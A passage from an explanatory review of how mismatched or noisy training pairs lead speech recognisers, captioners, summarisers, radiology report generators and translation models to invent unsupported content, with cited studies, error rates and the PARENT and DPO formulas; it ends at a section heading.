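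They ran the segments through OpenAI's service twice in the spring of 2023 and looked for cases where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some segments contained inventions in both runs, bringing the total to 312 of the 26,280 transcripts, or 1.2%, in line with the "roughly 1%" in the paper's abstract.

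The true rate was probably higher, because the search missed invented text that was the same both times. Stock phrases are the most likely to repeat word for word, so this method is especially likely to miss them.

The team judged 38% of the inventions harmful. The largest group, 19%, contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". Another 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses. Only 8% used the language of online video or broadcasting, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address. When one person's account of Cinderella broke off mid-sentence, Whisper finished it with "Thank you for watching!"

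Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, in 1.7% of their segments compared with 1.2% of other speakers' segments. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the team compared people of similar age, gender, race and education.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses lead recognisers to invent text. Recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for other speakers. Their regression estimates that an increase from 15% to 41% without a voice raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, other things being equal, while ten extra spoken words raise them by about 75%. Within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others). Pauses seem to matter, but they don't explain most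 of the invented text.

In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Some drop was to be expected, because inventions vary from run to run and the team had picked segments on which Whisper had failed. But 125 of them had failed in both spring runs, so chance alone can't explain a fall to 12. The team also tried the 187 segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable inventions. That comparison favours the competitors, because it uses only segments on which Whisper had failed.

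Press reports give much higher rates. Fortune (2024) quotes a University of Michigan researcher who found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. He was counting whole recordings, and the two figures are closer than they look. If every ten-second segment had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, a 19-minute recording would have an 80% chance of containing some. Fortune also reported that medical centres were adopting Whisper-based tools to transcribe consultations, although OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

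### Credits in other languages

Users working in languages other than English report the invented phrases that point most directly to subtitles. Healy quotes a report that Whisper transcribes complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, users got a credit for the public broadcaster ZDF, with the name of its youth service and the year 2017. On OpenAI's own forum, users complain in threads such as *Subtítulos creados por Amara.org* and *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc* that credits for the subtitling service Amara appear in their transcripts. Zolkepli adds Russian and Malay examples.

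| Language | Invented line, in English | Would a speaker normally say it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Translation by Nancy Qunqar | No | Healy |
| German | Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017 | No | Healy |
| French | Subtitles made by the Amara community | No | *Subtítulos creados por Amara.org* |
| Romanian | Don't forget to like and subscribe | Yes | Healy |
| Malay | Thank you for watching | Yes | Zolkepli |
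| Russian | To be continued | Sometimes | Zolkepli |

Whisper can also produce such lines over speech in a language it handles badly. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast, in Amharic, that never mentions online video. From about the tenth minute to the thirtieth, the first large version of Whisper filled the transcript with English requests to subscribe to "my channel". Large-v3 wrote similar lines for several minutes, such as "I hope you enjoyed this video". In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 made more character errors in Amharic than there were characters in the correct transcripts. The model may therefore get little more information about which words to write from Amharic speech than from music.

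Whisper may repeat an invented line because it transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows and can use the text from one window as context for the next. An invented line in that context makes the same line more likely to follow.

### What the phrases reveal about the data

The original Whisper models learned all their language from transcripts, with no earlier training on books or web pages, so their wording is good evidence of what those transcripts contained. When Whisper outputs a translator's name or a broadcaster's credit from 2017, that text almost certainly appeared in the transcripts.

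People seldom read credits aloud, so in almost all the training pairs that contained one, the text did not match the audio. Credits usually appear at the end of a video, which would explain why recognisers write them over silence.

"Thanks for watching" is weaker evidence of faulty transcripts, because presenters do say it. Suppose a presenter signs off and ten seconds of music follow within the same segment. The transcript is correct, but training still pairs the phrase with music. From many such pairs, the model could learn to output the phrase when no one is speaking, even if every transcript were correct. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got "thank you" from the sound of a jackhammer, but that more general phrase need not come from video sign-offs.

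The phrases also do not show which websites OpenAI used. Koenecke and colleagues support the link to YouTube with a news report that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, one of its language models. But Whisper produced those transcripts, and the report does not establish what Whisper was trained on. Radford and colleagues say only that their audio and transcripts came from the internet.

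Large-v3, the version in most of these tests, was trained mostly on transcripts produced by an earlier version, large-v2. According to Hugging Face's *Whisper*, the model's information page, OpenAI used one million hours of web audio with transcripts and four million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. Large-v3 may therefore have learned some of its stock phrases from text that large-v2 made up rather than from anyone's subtitles. The same page, which reuses text by OpenAI, attributes hallucination to noisy training data and offers the hypothesis that the model mixes predicting a likely next word with transcribing the audio. Outside OpenAI, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) is similarly cautious about the data, saying that segments without speech "may be paired with arbitrary text".

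Many invented phrases don't resemble subtitle credits or sign-offs. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's examples, a crowing rooster became "i'm the best", a car horn became "the train is coming up", and a barking dog became the word "dog" four times. The last two seem to reflect something in the sound. Zolkepli combined several public lists into a collection of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. He found that about 90% had appeared only once, and most of those were fragments of five words or more, such as a remark about a vehicle's mileage.

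Some of these one-off lines may come from mismatched pairs whose texts were all different, so the model would not have learned a recognisable phrase from them. Others may occur because a lone car horn or pure digital silence is unlike most of the model's training audio. The wording of a single transcript is not enough to tell which cause produced it.

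## What do models learn from text that says more than the input shows?

A partial mismatch between input and text is harder to notice than a complete one, such as a subtitle credit over music. A caption may describe a photograph accurately and then add the year. That extra detail may hardly change a score for the whole caption, such as CLIP similarity, and it is often true, because the writer knew more than the picture shows. A model trained on such captions learns to add the same kind of detail without having the writer's knowledge, as early versions of Whisper did with speakers' names.

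### Names and dates in alt text

People rarely write alt text from the picture alone. Someone who posts a concert photograph usually knows the city and the date, and may include both. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, the download page for a large set of captioned web images, reports that a large majority of the alt texts that passed its quality filters contained names, brands, dates or quotations. Google saw two problems with training a captioning model on these texts. Some of the details are not in the image, and to learn the others the model would have to recognise thousands of individual people and places while also learning to write descriptions. Google suggested leaving names to a separate system with access to other evidence, such as a photograph's GPS data.

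Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) dealt with both problems in *Conceptual Captions* by rewriting the captions. Their software worked in five steps, and nobody checked the pairs by hand.

| Step | What the software discards | Share of incoming pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters | Images of unsuitable size or shape, adult content | Over 65% |
| Text filters | Search keywords, hashtags, strongly emotional or adult text | About 97% |
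| Matching | Pairs in which no word fits a label from an image classifier | About 60% |
| Name replacement | Texts that become too short or inconsistent without their names | About 20% |
| Rare terms | Terms with 100 mentions or fewer | Not given |

Sharma and Soricut (2018) report in a blog post, also titled *Conceptual Captions*, that the process began with over 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages and kept 3.3 million, rejecting 99.94%. The four published rates would leave about 17 million images, so the last step probably removed most of those, unless the earlier filters were stricter than the rounded rates.

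The matching step removes unrelated text but does little about added details, because a caption needs only one matching word to pass. "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" would pass on the word "crowd". The fourth step removes the city, leaving "Crowd at a concert". It also deletes dates and replaces people's names with general terms, so a caption naming former Miss World Priyanka Chopra becomes "actor on the red carpet".

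Human raters judged about 90% of the finished captions to be accurate. Strictly, "actor" is still ungrounded, since a picture of a woman on a red carpet does not show what she does for a living. But "actor" is much easier to guess than a name, because it is right for many such pictures, while the probability of a name would be split among thousands.

It is less clear whether the rewriting made captioners invent less. Sharma and Soricut report that human raters rated captioners trained on Conceptual Captions higher than those trained on COCO, a smaller set with human-written captions, when both were tested on photographs from neither dataset. However, Conceptual Captions has more than 25 times as many images as COCO, and they come from all over the web, so the comparison does not show how much the name replacement contributed.

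The rewriting also removed details that a camera can capture. A larger successor, *Conceptual 12M* (2021), kept place names and brands and masked only people's names, for privacy. "Chevrolet" appears 12,181 times in its 12.4 million captions and once in the earlier dataset. "Zanzibar" appears 1,138 times and never in the earlier dataset. The original software removed both kinds of name, even though the make of a car is often visible in a photograph and the name of an island usually is not.

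Keeping such words made the captions fit their images less well. Two raters judged 76.6% of a sample of 100 captions to be a good fit, compared with 90.3% for the earlier dataset. The looser captions were still useful as a first stage of training. A model trained on them and then on COCO had a CIDEr score of 87.4 on a test with many objects missing from COCO, compared with 54.7 for a model trained on COCO alone. Without the second stage, the model did worse than the one trained only on COCO. The model apparently learned what many more things look like from the looser captions, and what a caption should contain from the human-written ones. However, CIDEr scores do not measure how many unsupported details the model still wrote.

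### Summaries that begin where the article does

XSum, introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), is a dataset of 226,711 BBC news articles. Each article opens with a sentence in which the journalist introduces the story. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the input. *What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019) describes the task as answering the question in its title in one sentence.

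An article's opening sentence is a good summary for a reader, but it often gives facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, the reference text gives the year of the election, 2016, which appears nowhere in the input.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. They took 500 articles from the XSum test set, each with its reference summary and summaries from four models trained on XSum. Three trained annotators marked every span of words that the article did not support and recorded whether it misrepresented something in the article or added something new. A summary counted as unsupported only if it contained at least one word that all three had marked.

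| Writer of the summary | Misrepresents the article | Adds unsupported content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists (reference texts) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, which also uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, a Transformer pretrained on other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

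The models added content nearly as often as the journalists, as one would expect of models that imitate their training texts. But they misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. The reference texts can't explain most of those errors, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to the models' poor understanding of whole documents.

Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. Three annotators did check the models' unsupported summaries, looking for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. All three agreed that the whole summary was true in only 3% to 11% of cases, depending on the model. The models had learned to add the kinds of details that journalists add, but mostly lacked the information to get them right.

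Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the added content was wrong, but this test doesn't support a figure that high. One false word or one dissenting annotator was enough to disqualify a summary, so many true additions must have gone uncounted. This may partly explain why their result differs from the work cited by Li and colleagues, in which more than half of the added names and other entities were correct.

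BertS2S had the highest share of true additions. It was pretrained on a large amount of text before its training on XSum, and Maynez and colleagues think it could draw on facts from that text. Another pretrained model, a version of GPT, correctly added "2016" to its summary of the Goldsmith article, but it wrongly gave the candidate's name as "Zac Goldwin" and his party as Labour.

Some errors come from the task rather than the reference texts. A one-sentence summary of a long article has to reword and combine, which is more error-prone than copying. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied how much models had to reword the article and had people check the summaries for accuracy. Accuracy generally fell as rewording increased, but how fast it fell depended partly on the model's training data.

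### Scoring text against a table as well as a reference

Reference texts with extra facts also distort evaluation, as they did for Filippova's biography models. ROUGE, the usual overlap score for summaries, correlated at most 0.20 with the XSum annotators' judgments of whether the article supported the summary.

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) presents a partial correction for this problem in text generated from tables, developed on the biography dataset WikiBio. By the paper's estimate, 62% of WikiBio's opening sentences state something missing from the table of facts. The figure is approximate because the three workers who judged each sentence sometimes disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from a table.

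One WikiBio table lists Michael Dahlquist's dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation (drummer). The reference text says that he was "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table does not mention the band. Dhingra and colleagues wrote and scored three alternative texts, all of which begin with his name, his dates and the words "was a drummer".

| Words after "was a drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
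|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because it shares the words "in the" and "band" with the reference. ROUGE ranks the most informative correct sentence last. PARENT, the score that Dhingra and colleagues propose, ranks all three correctly because it uses the table as well as the reference.

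PARENT first estimates how well the table supports each short word sequence g, of one to four words. The simpler of its two methods is to count words:

w(g) = (number of words in g that appear in the table) / (number of words in g)

For "Silkworm" this gives 0, for "Washington" 1, and for "Seattle band Silkworm" one third.

The second step measures precision, or how much of the output is correct. A sequence earns 1 point if it also appears in the reference and w(g) points if it does not. The model therefore gets full credit for "Washington" and none for "Grateful". BLEU would count "Washington" as an error. PARENT averages the points for each sequence length, then takes the geometric mean of the four averages.

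The third step measures how much of the reference the output covers, but weights each sequence in the reference by w(g):

recall(reference) = Σ w(g) · (matches of g in the output) / Σ w(g) · (occurrences of g in the reference)

Since w("Silkworm") is 0, a model loses nothing here for leaving that word out. PARENT again combines the results for the four lengths.

If PARENT stopped there, a model could do well while ignoring table facts that the reference omits. A fourth step therefore checks each table entry for the share of its words that appear in the output in the same order, and averages these shares. The two kinds of recall combine as

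recall = recall(reference)^(1 − λ) · recall(table)^λ

where λ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the reference itself covers little of the table. On WikiBio it averages 0.6. The final score is an F-score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues ranked 16 models using 8,800 human comparisons between pairs of sentences, covering 1,100 tables. The average correlation with the human ranking was 0.84 for PARENT, 0.48 for BLEU and about zero for ROUGE. Among 13 versions of the same model with different settings, ROUGE had a correlation of −0.59, so a developer who used ROUGE to choose settings would tend to pick the worse versions. Without the support weights w(g), PARENT's correlation fell to 0.17.

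PARENT succeeds partly because the raters were instructed to count any information missing from the table against a sentence, even if it was true, and PARENT uses nearly the same rule. The raters also ranked the best family of models above the real Wikipedia sentences. PARENT is much less reliable for single sentences, agreeing with the raters on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

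The metric still gives full credit to an unsupported word if it appears in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to produce a word like "Silkworm" by chance. That is reasonable for a band's name, but a model could often guess "American" correctly. A better metric also only helps developers notice invented content, and a model trained on the same sentences will still learn to imitate them.

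### Earlier scans that the model never saw

Radiology reports teach models to invent details in the same way that noisy web data does, even though they are clinical records written by professionals. Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and report what has changed. If developers pair the report with only the new X-ray, nothing in the input supports a phrase like "unchanged from the prior radiograph". The model learns to write such phrases even for patients who have no earlier X-rays.

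In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports, for 18 words that typically signal a comparison with an earlier scan. At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports. The share that make such comparisons is somewhat lower, because the search also caught phrases such as "degenerative changes", which describe a condition rather than a difference between scans.

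Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons from the training data. One method used a small model to flag sentences and GPT-3 to rewrite them. The other labelled each word "keep" or "remove" and deleted the words labelled "remove". This second method was cheaper and more accurate, and it cut the number of comparison words in the collection from 259,376 to 82,074.

Deleting the comparison works for "large mass, unchanged" but not for "heart size is stable", where it leaves no description of the heart. Only someone who looks at the X-ray can supply one. A radiologist and two medical students did this by hand for the test set. The automatic method left some fragments without verbs, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

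After retraining on the edited reports, Ramesh and colleagues' system matched the hand-corrected test reports slightly better, and its best score for similarity of meaning rose from 0.229 to 0.235. The researchers say it also invented far fewer comparisons, but they support this with example reports rather than a count. The system builds its reports from sentences stored in the training collection, so cleaning the collection directly cleans the output. A model that writes its own sentences would be a harder test of whether cleaning the training data helps.

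Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, worked with a model of that kind. They had GPT-4 edit the comparisons out of 19,806 reports, which gave them two versions of each. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour one version over the other by minimising

−log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

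Here x is the X-ray with any background notes, y₊ is the edited report and y₋ is the original. π is the probability the model assigns to a report, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the edited report becomes more probable relative to the original. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the text it is given, while DPO can also lower the probability of the unwanted version.

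The two versions of most reports share many lines, so Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving the lines without comparisons half weight or no weight.

| Training | Lines citing earlier exams, per report | Reports citing any | Reports with a major error (33 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
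| DPO, other lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| DPO, other lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

DPO reduced the invented references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The first two columns come from a keyword search that tends to overcount, but radiologists who reviewed 33 studies blind found the same pattern. They found major errors in 28 of the 33 reports from the version with the fewest invented references, compared with 21 from the original model. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to prefer the other two versions.

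Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the second row that better data alone cannot solve the problem, but their data does not support that. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, and they counted 23,169 lines in the edited reports that still cited an earlier exam, or about 1.2 per report. A model that imitated those reports would cite earlier exams about as often as the fine-tuned model did. They do not show what fine-tuning on fully cleaned reports would do.

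The other approach is to leave the reports unchanged and give the model the earlier scans. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) supplies the previous image and its report when available. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds up to two earlier studies, the reason for the scan and other notes. Kang, Lee and colleagues report that these additions reduced invented comparisons by 12.2% in the findings section of reports and by 18.0% in the concluding section. These reductions are much smaller than those from DPO, although the models and the ways of counting differ. However, a model given earlier scans can make real comparisons, which DPO teaches it to avoid. Newer systems, such as the one in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), also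 include the earlier X-ray and its findings in the prompt only if they exist.

Some of these systems still often produce hallucinations of all kinds. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* compares models on X-rays of emergency patients. Reviewers marked hallucinations in 5.4% to 17.4% of their assessments of reports from four models, with MAIRA-2 the highest. The rate for a fifth model, AIRead, was 0.3%.

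### When is an added detail a fault?

Researchers do not agree on whether a true but unsupported detail is an error, as Maynez and colleagues note. They accept such a detail if it makes the summary better. Dhingra and colleagues told their raters to penalize every such detail. The stricter rule is easier to apply but can be pedantic. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, a summary that calls him "President Obama" can count as unsupported.

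For training, it matters more whether the model, when someone uses it, can get the detail from its input or from what it has already learned. A captioner can learn to recognise a car as a Chevrolet, and a summariser trained on a lot of news may be able to supply the year of a London election. But a model cannot tell from one X-ray whether a shadow has grown since last month, so training on such comparisons can only teach it to guess.

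What a model already knows therefore affects which texts are safe to train it on. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of answers that the models did not already know. The models learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and as they learned them, their tendency to give false answers to other questions rose linearly. This happened even though the new answers were correct for their questions, because they went beyond what the models knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) confirms the effect. Accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts, but it stayed stable when the training contained only familiar ones. One explanation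 from earlier work, reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

How the text will be used also matters. A politician's name may help a blind reader more than the word "person", and a captioner that also reads the surrounding web page could have good evidence for the name. A speaker's name that nobody said doesn't belong in a transcript, even if it is correct. Radiology reports need the strictest standard, because a doctor who reads "unchanged" will assume that someone compared two scans. If the model only guessed, the word is misleading even when the guess is right. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the doctor whether the heart is a normal size.

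## Do mismatched pairs cause the inventions, or do other causes explain them?

Mismatched pairs can cause inventions by themselves. When researchers add such pairs to a training set and change nothing else, the model writes ungrounded text that it did not write without them. But models trained on carefully matched pairs also write ungrounded text, so mismatched pairs can't be the only cause. Ji and colleagues list two groups of causes in their survey, one in the data and one in training and text generation.

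### Planting bad pairs in translation data

The most direct evidence comes from Raunak and colleagues, who took 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and added 21,000 bad ones, about 12% of the new total. The bad pairs joined real sentences, mostly from a second collection, to unrelated translations. The team made four versions of this noise, trained one model on the original data plus each version, and trained a fifth on the original data alone. They then did the same for translation from English into German.

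Each model translated the same 21 probe sentences, which were of the same kind as those in the bad pairs. The table shows how many translations the team identified by hand as inventions.

| Added pairs | Into English | Into German | BLEU on the ordinary test, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.65 |
| Different sources, different texts | 7 (33.3%) | 3 (14.3%) | 33.75 |
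| Different sources, 21 repeated texts | 9 (42.9%) | 2 (9.5%) | 33.26 |
| 21 repeated sources, different texts | 16 looping (76.2%) | 10 looping (47.6%) | 34.03 |
| 21 wrong pairs, 1,000 copies of each | All 21 memorised | All 21 memorised | 33.89 |

When the noise consisted of 21 repeated texts, eight of the nine English inventions and both German ones were exact copies of a training text. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation that the speaker hopes to avoid, the model wrote "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". This looks similar to how Whisper writes the same credit for different pieces of music.

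The looping outputs came from models that were trained on each probe sentence 1,000 times, with a different unrelated text each time. One output began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued similarly. A source sentence with 1,000 unrelated translations doesn't help the model predict what to write, so it probably strings together the most common words. Peng and colleagues' speech model, which got stuck repeating a few tokens after training on poorly filtered YouTube subtitles, may have had a similar problem.

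The model trained without added noise produced no inventions on these sentences, so the bad pairs almost certainly caused the inventions in English. But the experiment had only one model per condition and 21 outputs to judge, so a difference of two inventions to none could easily be chance. It is also unclear why the repeated texts did so much less harm in translation into German.

BLEU scores on the ordinary test set showed almost no sign of the problem. They changed by at most 0.4 points, and three of the four noisy models scored slightly higher than the clean one. The test sentences resembled the 160,000 original pairs, whereas the probes resembled the 21,000 bad ones. The noise was therefore concentrated on one kind of input, which the mixture formula represents by giving each kind its own ε(x).

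### Training one model on another's output

Developers often train a translation model on translations by an earlier model, because these are more uniform than human ones. Raunak and colleagues tested how this affects inventions. They had each German–English model translate the original training sentences, then ran an automatic detector on the translations. The detector took the 1% least similar to their source and counted those that looped or that also appeared as the translation of a different sentence.

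The original data contained 41 suspect translations. The model trained without added noise produced 120, and the model trained on 21 repeated texts produced 688. The other three noisy models produced between 119 and 136, about as many as the model without added noise, so repeated texts were the only noise that clearly increased the number of suspect translations.

The rise from 41 to 120 happened without any planted noise. Some of it may be harmless, since a model tends to translate similar sentences in the same way. The original data also had faults. In one pair, a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" is matched with the English text "it looks like the technological problem is solved".

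The effect was much larger in back-translation, where developers have a model translate ordinary text to create extra training pairs. The team translated a million English sentences into German. The detector flagged 7,280 translations by the model trained on repeated texts and 5,009 by the model trained on entirely different texts, but only 3 and 12 by the other two models. The detector could flag at most 10,000, so 7,280 is probably far too low. The model trained on repeated texts gave 176,184 translations that it also used for another sentence, compared with fewer than 70 for each of the other two.

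In back-translation, the machine-written German becomes the input and the original English becomes the reference text. A stock German sentence would then be paired with many different English texts, the pattern that led to looping in the first experiment. Raunak and colleagues did not train a model on these pairs to see whether it would loop.

### Which kinds of noise do harm?

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, began by examining 200 German–English pairs from a raw version of ParaCrawl. They found that 23% were acceptable, and that in 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other. Kreutzer and colleagues reported much better figures for ParaCrawl, but they used a filtered version.

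Khayrallah and Koehn simulated five faults to find out which ones matter, adding each separately to a clean training set in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data. The table gives BLEU scores for some of these mixtures. Training on the clean data alone gave 27.2.

| Added pairs | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| English text with scrambled words | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
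| French text instead of English | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| German text left untranslated | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Correct pairs of up to five words | 27.8 | 28.0 | Not tested |
| Raw ParaCrawl | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

When Khayrallah and Koehn made unrelated sentence pairs half of the training data, BLEU fell by only 1.9 points. They created these pairs by shuffling the clean data, so the wrong translations were spread across every kind of sentence, and each kind still had plenty of correct ones. In Raunak and colleagues' experiment, almost all the sentences that resembled the probes had wrong translations. The two results suggest that the concentration of the noise matters more than its total amount. However, Khayrallah and Koehn measured BLEU rather than counting inventions, and BLEU hardly changed in response to the inventions in Raunak and colleagues' experiment.

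The results for the French pairs support the same conclusion. When half the training texts were French, only 6.7% of the translations were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the source of the French pairs, which contained a different kind of writing from the test.

Untranslated text was disastrous because it teaches the model to copy the source, a simple rule that works for any input. With 20% of such pairs added, 60% of the outputs were exact copies. An older statistical system, which translates by looking up phrases, copied at most one sentence when trained on the same data, and its BLEU fell by only 2.9 points even at the highest level of noise. The harm from bad pairs therefore depends on the type of model as well as the data.

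### Cleaning the data

The reverse experiment is to remove faults from training data. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used lists of facts about restaurants paired with descriptions written by crowd workers. Up to 40% of the descriptions leave out or add information. For example, one list places a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside, but the worker's description places it in the city centre.

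They kept the descriptions and corrected the lists to match, using a program that recognises facts from their wording. The program made mistakes of its own, and 19.5% of the 200 corrected pairs they checked by hand were still not fully correct. They then trained the same text generators on the original and corrected data, and counted missing, added and wrong facts in the output as a share of all facts in the input.

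A standard generator's error rate fell from 15.94% to 0.97%. The rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12% for a version that also ranks several candidate texts by how well they match the facts. A generator with a different design barely improved, from 31.51% to 29.37%.

Nearly all of this improvement came from fewer omissions. The standard generator's rate of missing facts fell from 15.77% to 0.56%, while its rate of added facts rose slightly, from 0.06% to 0.20%. The experiment shows that models imitate faults in their training texts, but the fault here was omission. Additions were also hard to detect, because many test lists already contained all eight kinds of fact that the program could recognise.

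The corrected test set is a better test of invention because its lists are more varied. On this set, the standard generator's rate of added facts was 0.34% after training on the original data, 0.43% after training on data corrected only for omissions, and 0.02% after training on data corrected only for additions. These rates are very low, but they are averages over five training runs and fit the idea that unsupported facts in training texts lead to unsupported facts in the output.

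The correction also raised the number of different fact lists in the training data from 4,862 to 8,362, and Dušek and colleagues say this variety may account for some of the benefit.

### Inventions from well-matched captions

People wrote COCO's captions while looking at the images, so the captions should seldom mention things that are not there. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues tested how often models trained on COCO mention absent objects. Their measure, CHAIR, covers 80 kinds of object and counts an object as present if COCO's object labels or any human caption for the image includes it. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, applying it to detailed image descriptions.

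Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of generated captions named an absent object. CHAIR can't reveal errors in the human captions, because it counts any object they mention as present. But the models' mistakes look more like learned word associations than copies of bad captions. The most common invention was a dining table, often after "sitting" or "on top of". The word "kitchen" was often followed by a sink that wasn't in the image.

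Rohrbach and colleagues compared these mistakes with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. The captioners that invented most tended to make mistakes that matched the word-only model's predictions, while the mistakes of those that invented least were closer to the image model's.

The network's design also made a large difference. A captioner that could focus on different parts of the image invented objects in 10.8% of its captions. The figure was 14.2% for a version without that ability but with the same detailed image data, and 25.7% for one that received only a summary of the whole image. All three trained on the same captions, so faults in the captions can't explain the increase.

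A poor view of the image can have the same effect as mismatched pairs. If a model can't distinguish people sitting on benches from people sitting on walls, "bench" will fit only some of the images that look alike to it, even if every caption is correct. The model then learns to guess, just as it would if some of the captions were wrong.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

During training, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. In use, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so one early mistake can put it in a situation that did not occur in training. This difference is called exposure bias.

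Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a German–English model trained on medical texts. Native German speakers judged its translations, counting one as an invention if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The rate of inventions was 1% to 2% on medical texts and 33% to 35% on software, law, film subtitles and the Koran.

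Wang and Sennrich then gave the model further training on its own translations. For each source sentence x, the model wrote four translations, and training reduced their expected error

Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y),

where ỹ is one of the four, P(ỹ | x) is its probability relative to the others, and Δ is its distance from the reference text y, measured as one minus a form of BLEU. This lowered the rate of inventions on unfamiliar subjects from 35% to 29% for one version of the model, and from 33% to 26% for another. Exposure bias therefore seems to be a partial cause. The size of the drop is only a rough guide to its share, because the extra training also rewards good translations in general and may not remove the bias completely.

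They also compared the probabilities that the original model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. For texts on unfamiliar subjects, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only at the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so a translation that started badly was unlikely to recover.

One source sentence, from the Koran, is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model produced "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a warning from a medicine leaflet. Both sentences contain "not", which may have been enough to trigger the wrong output.

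### Unfamiliar speech

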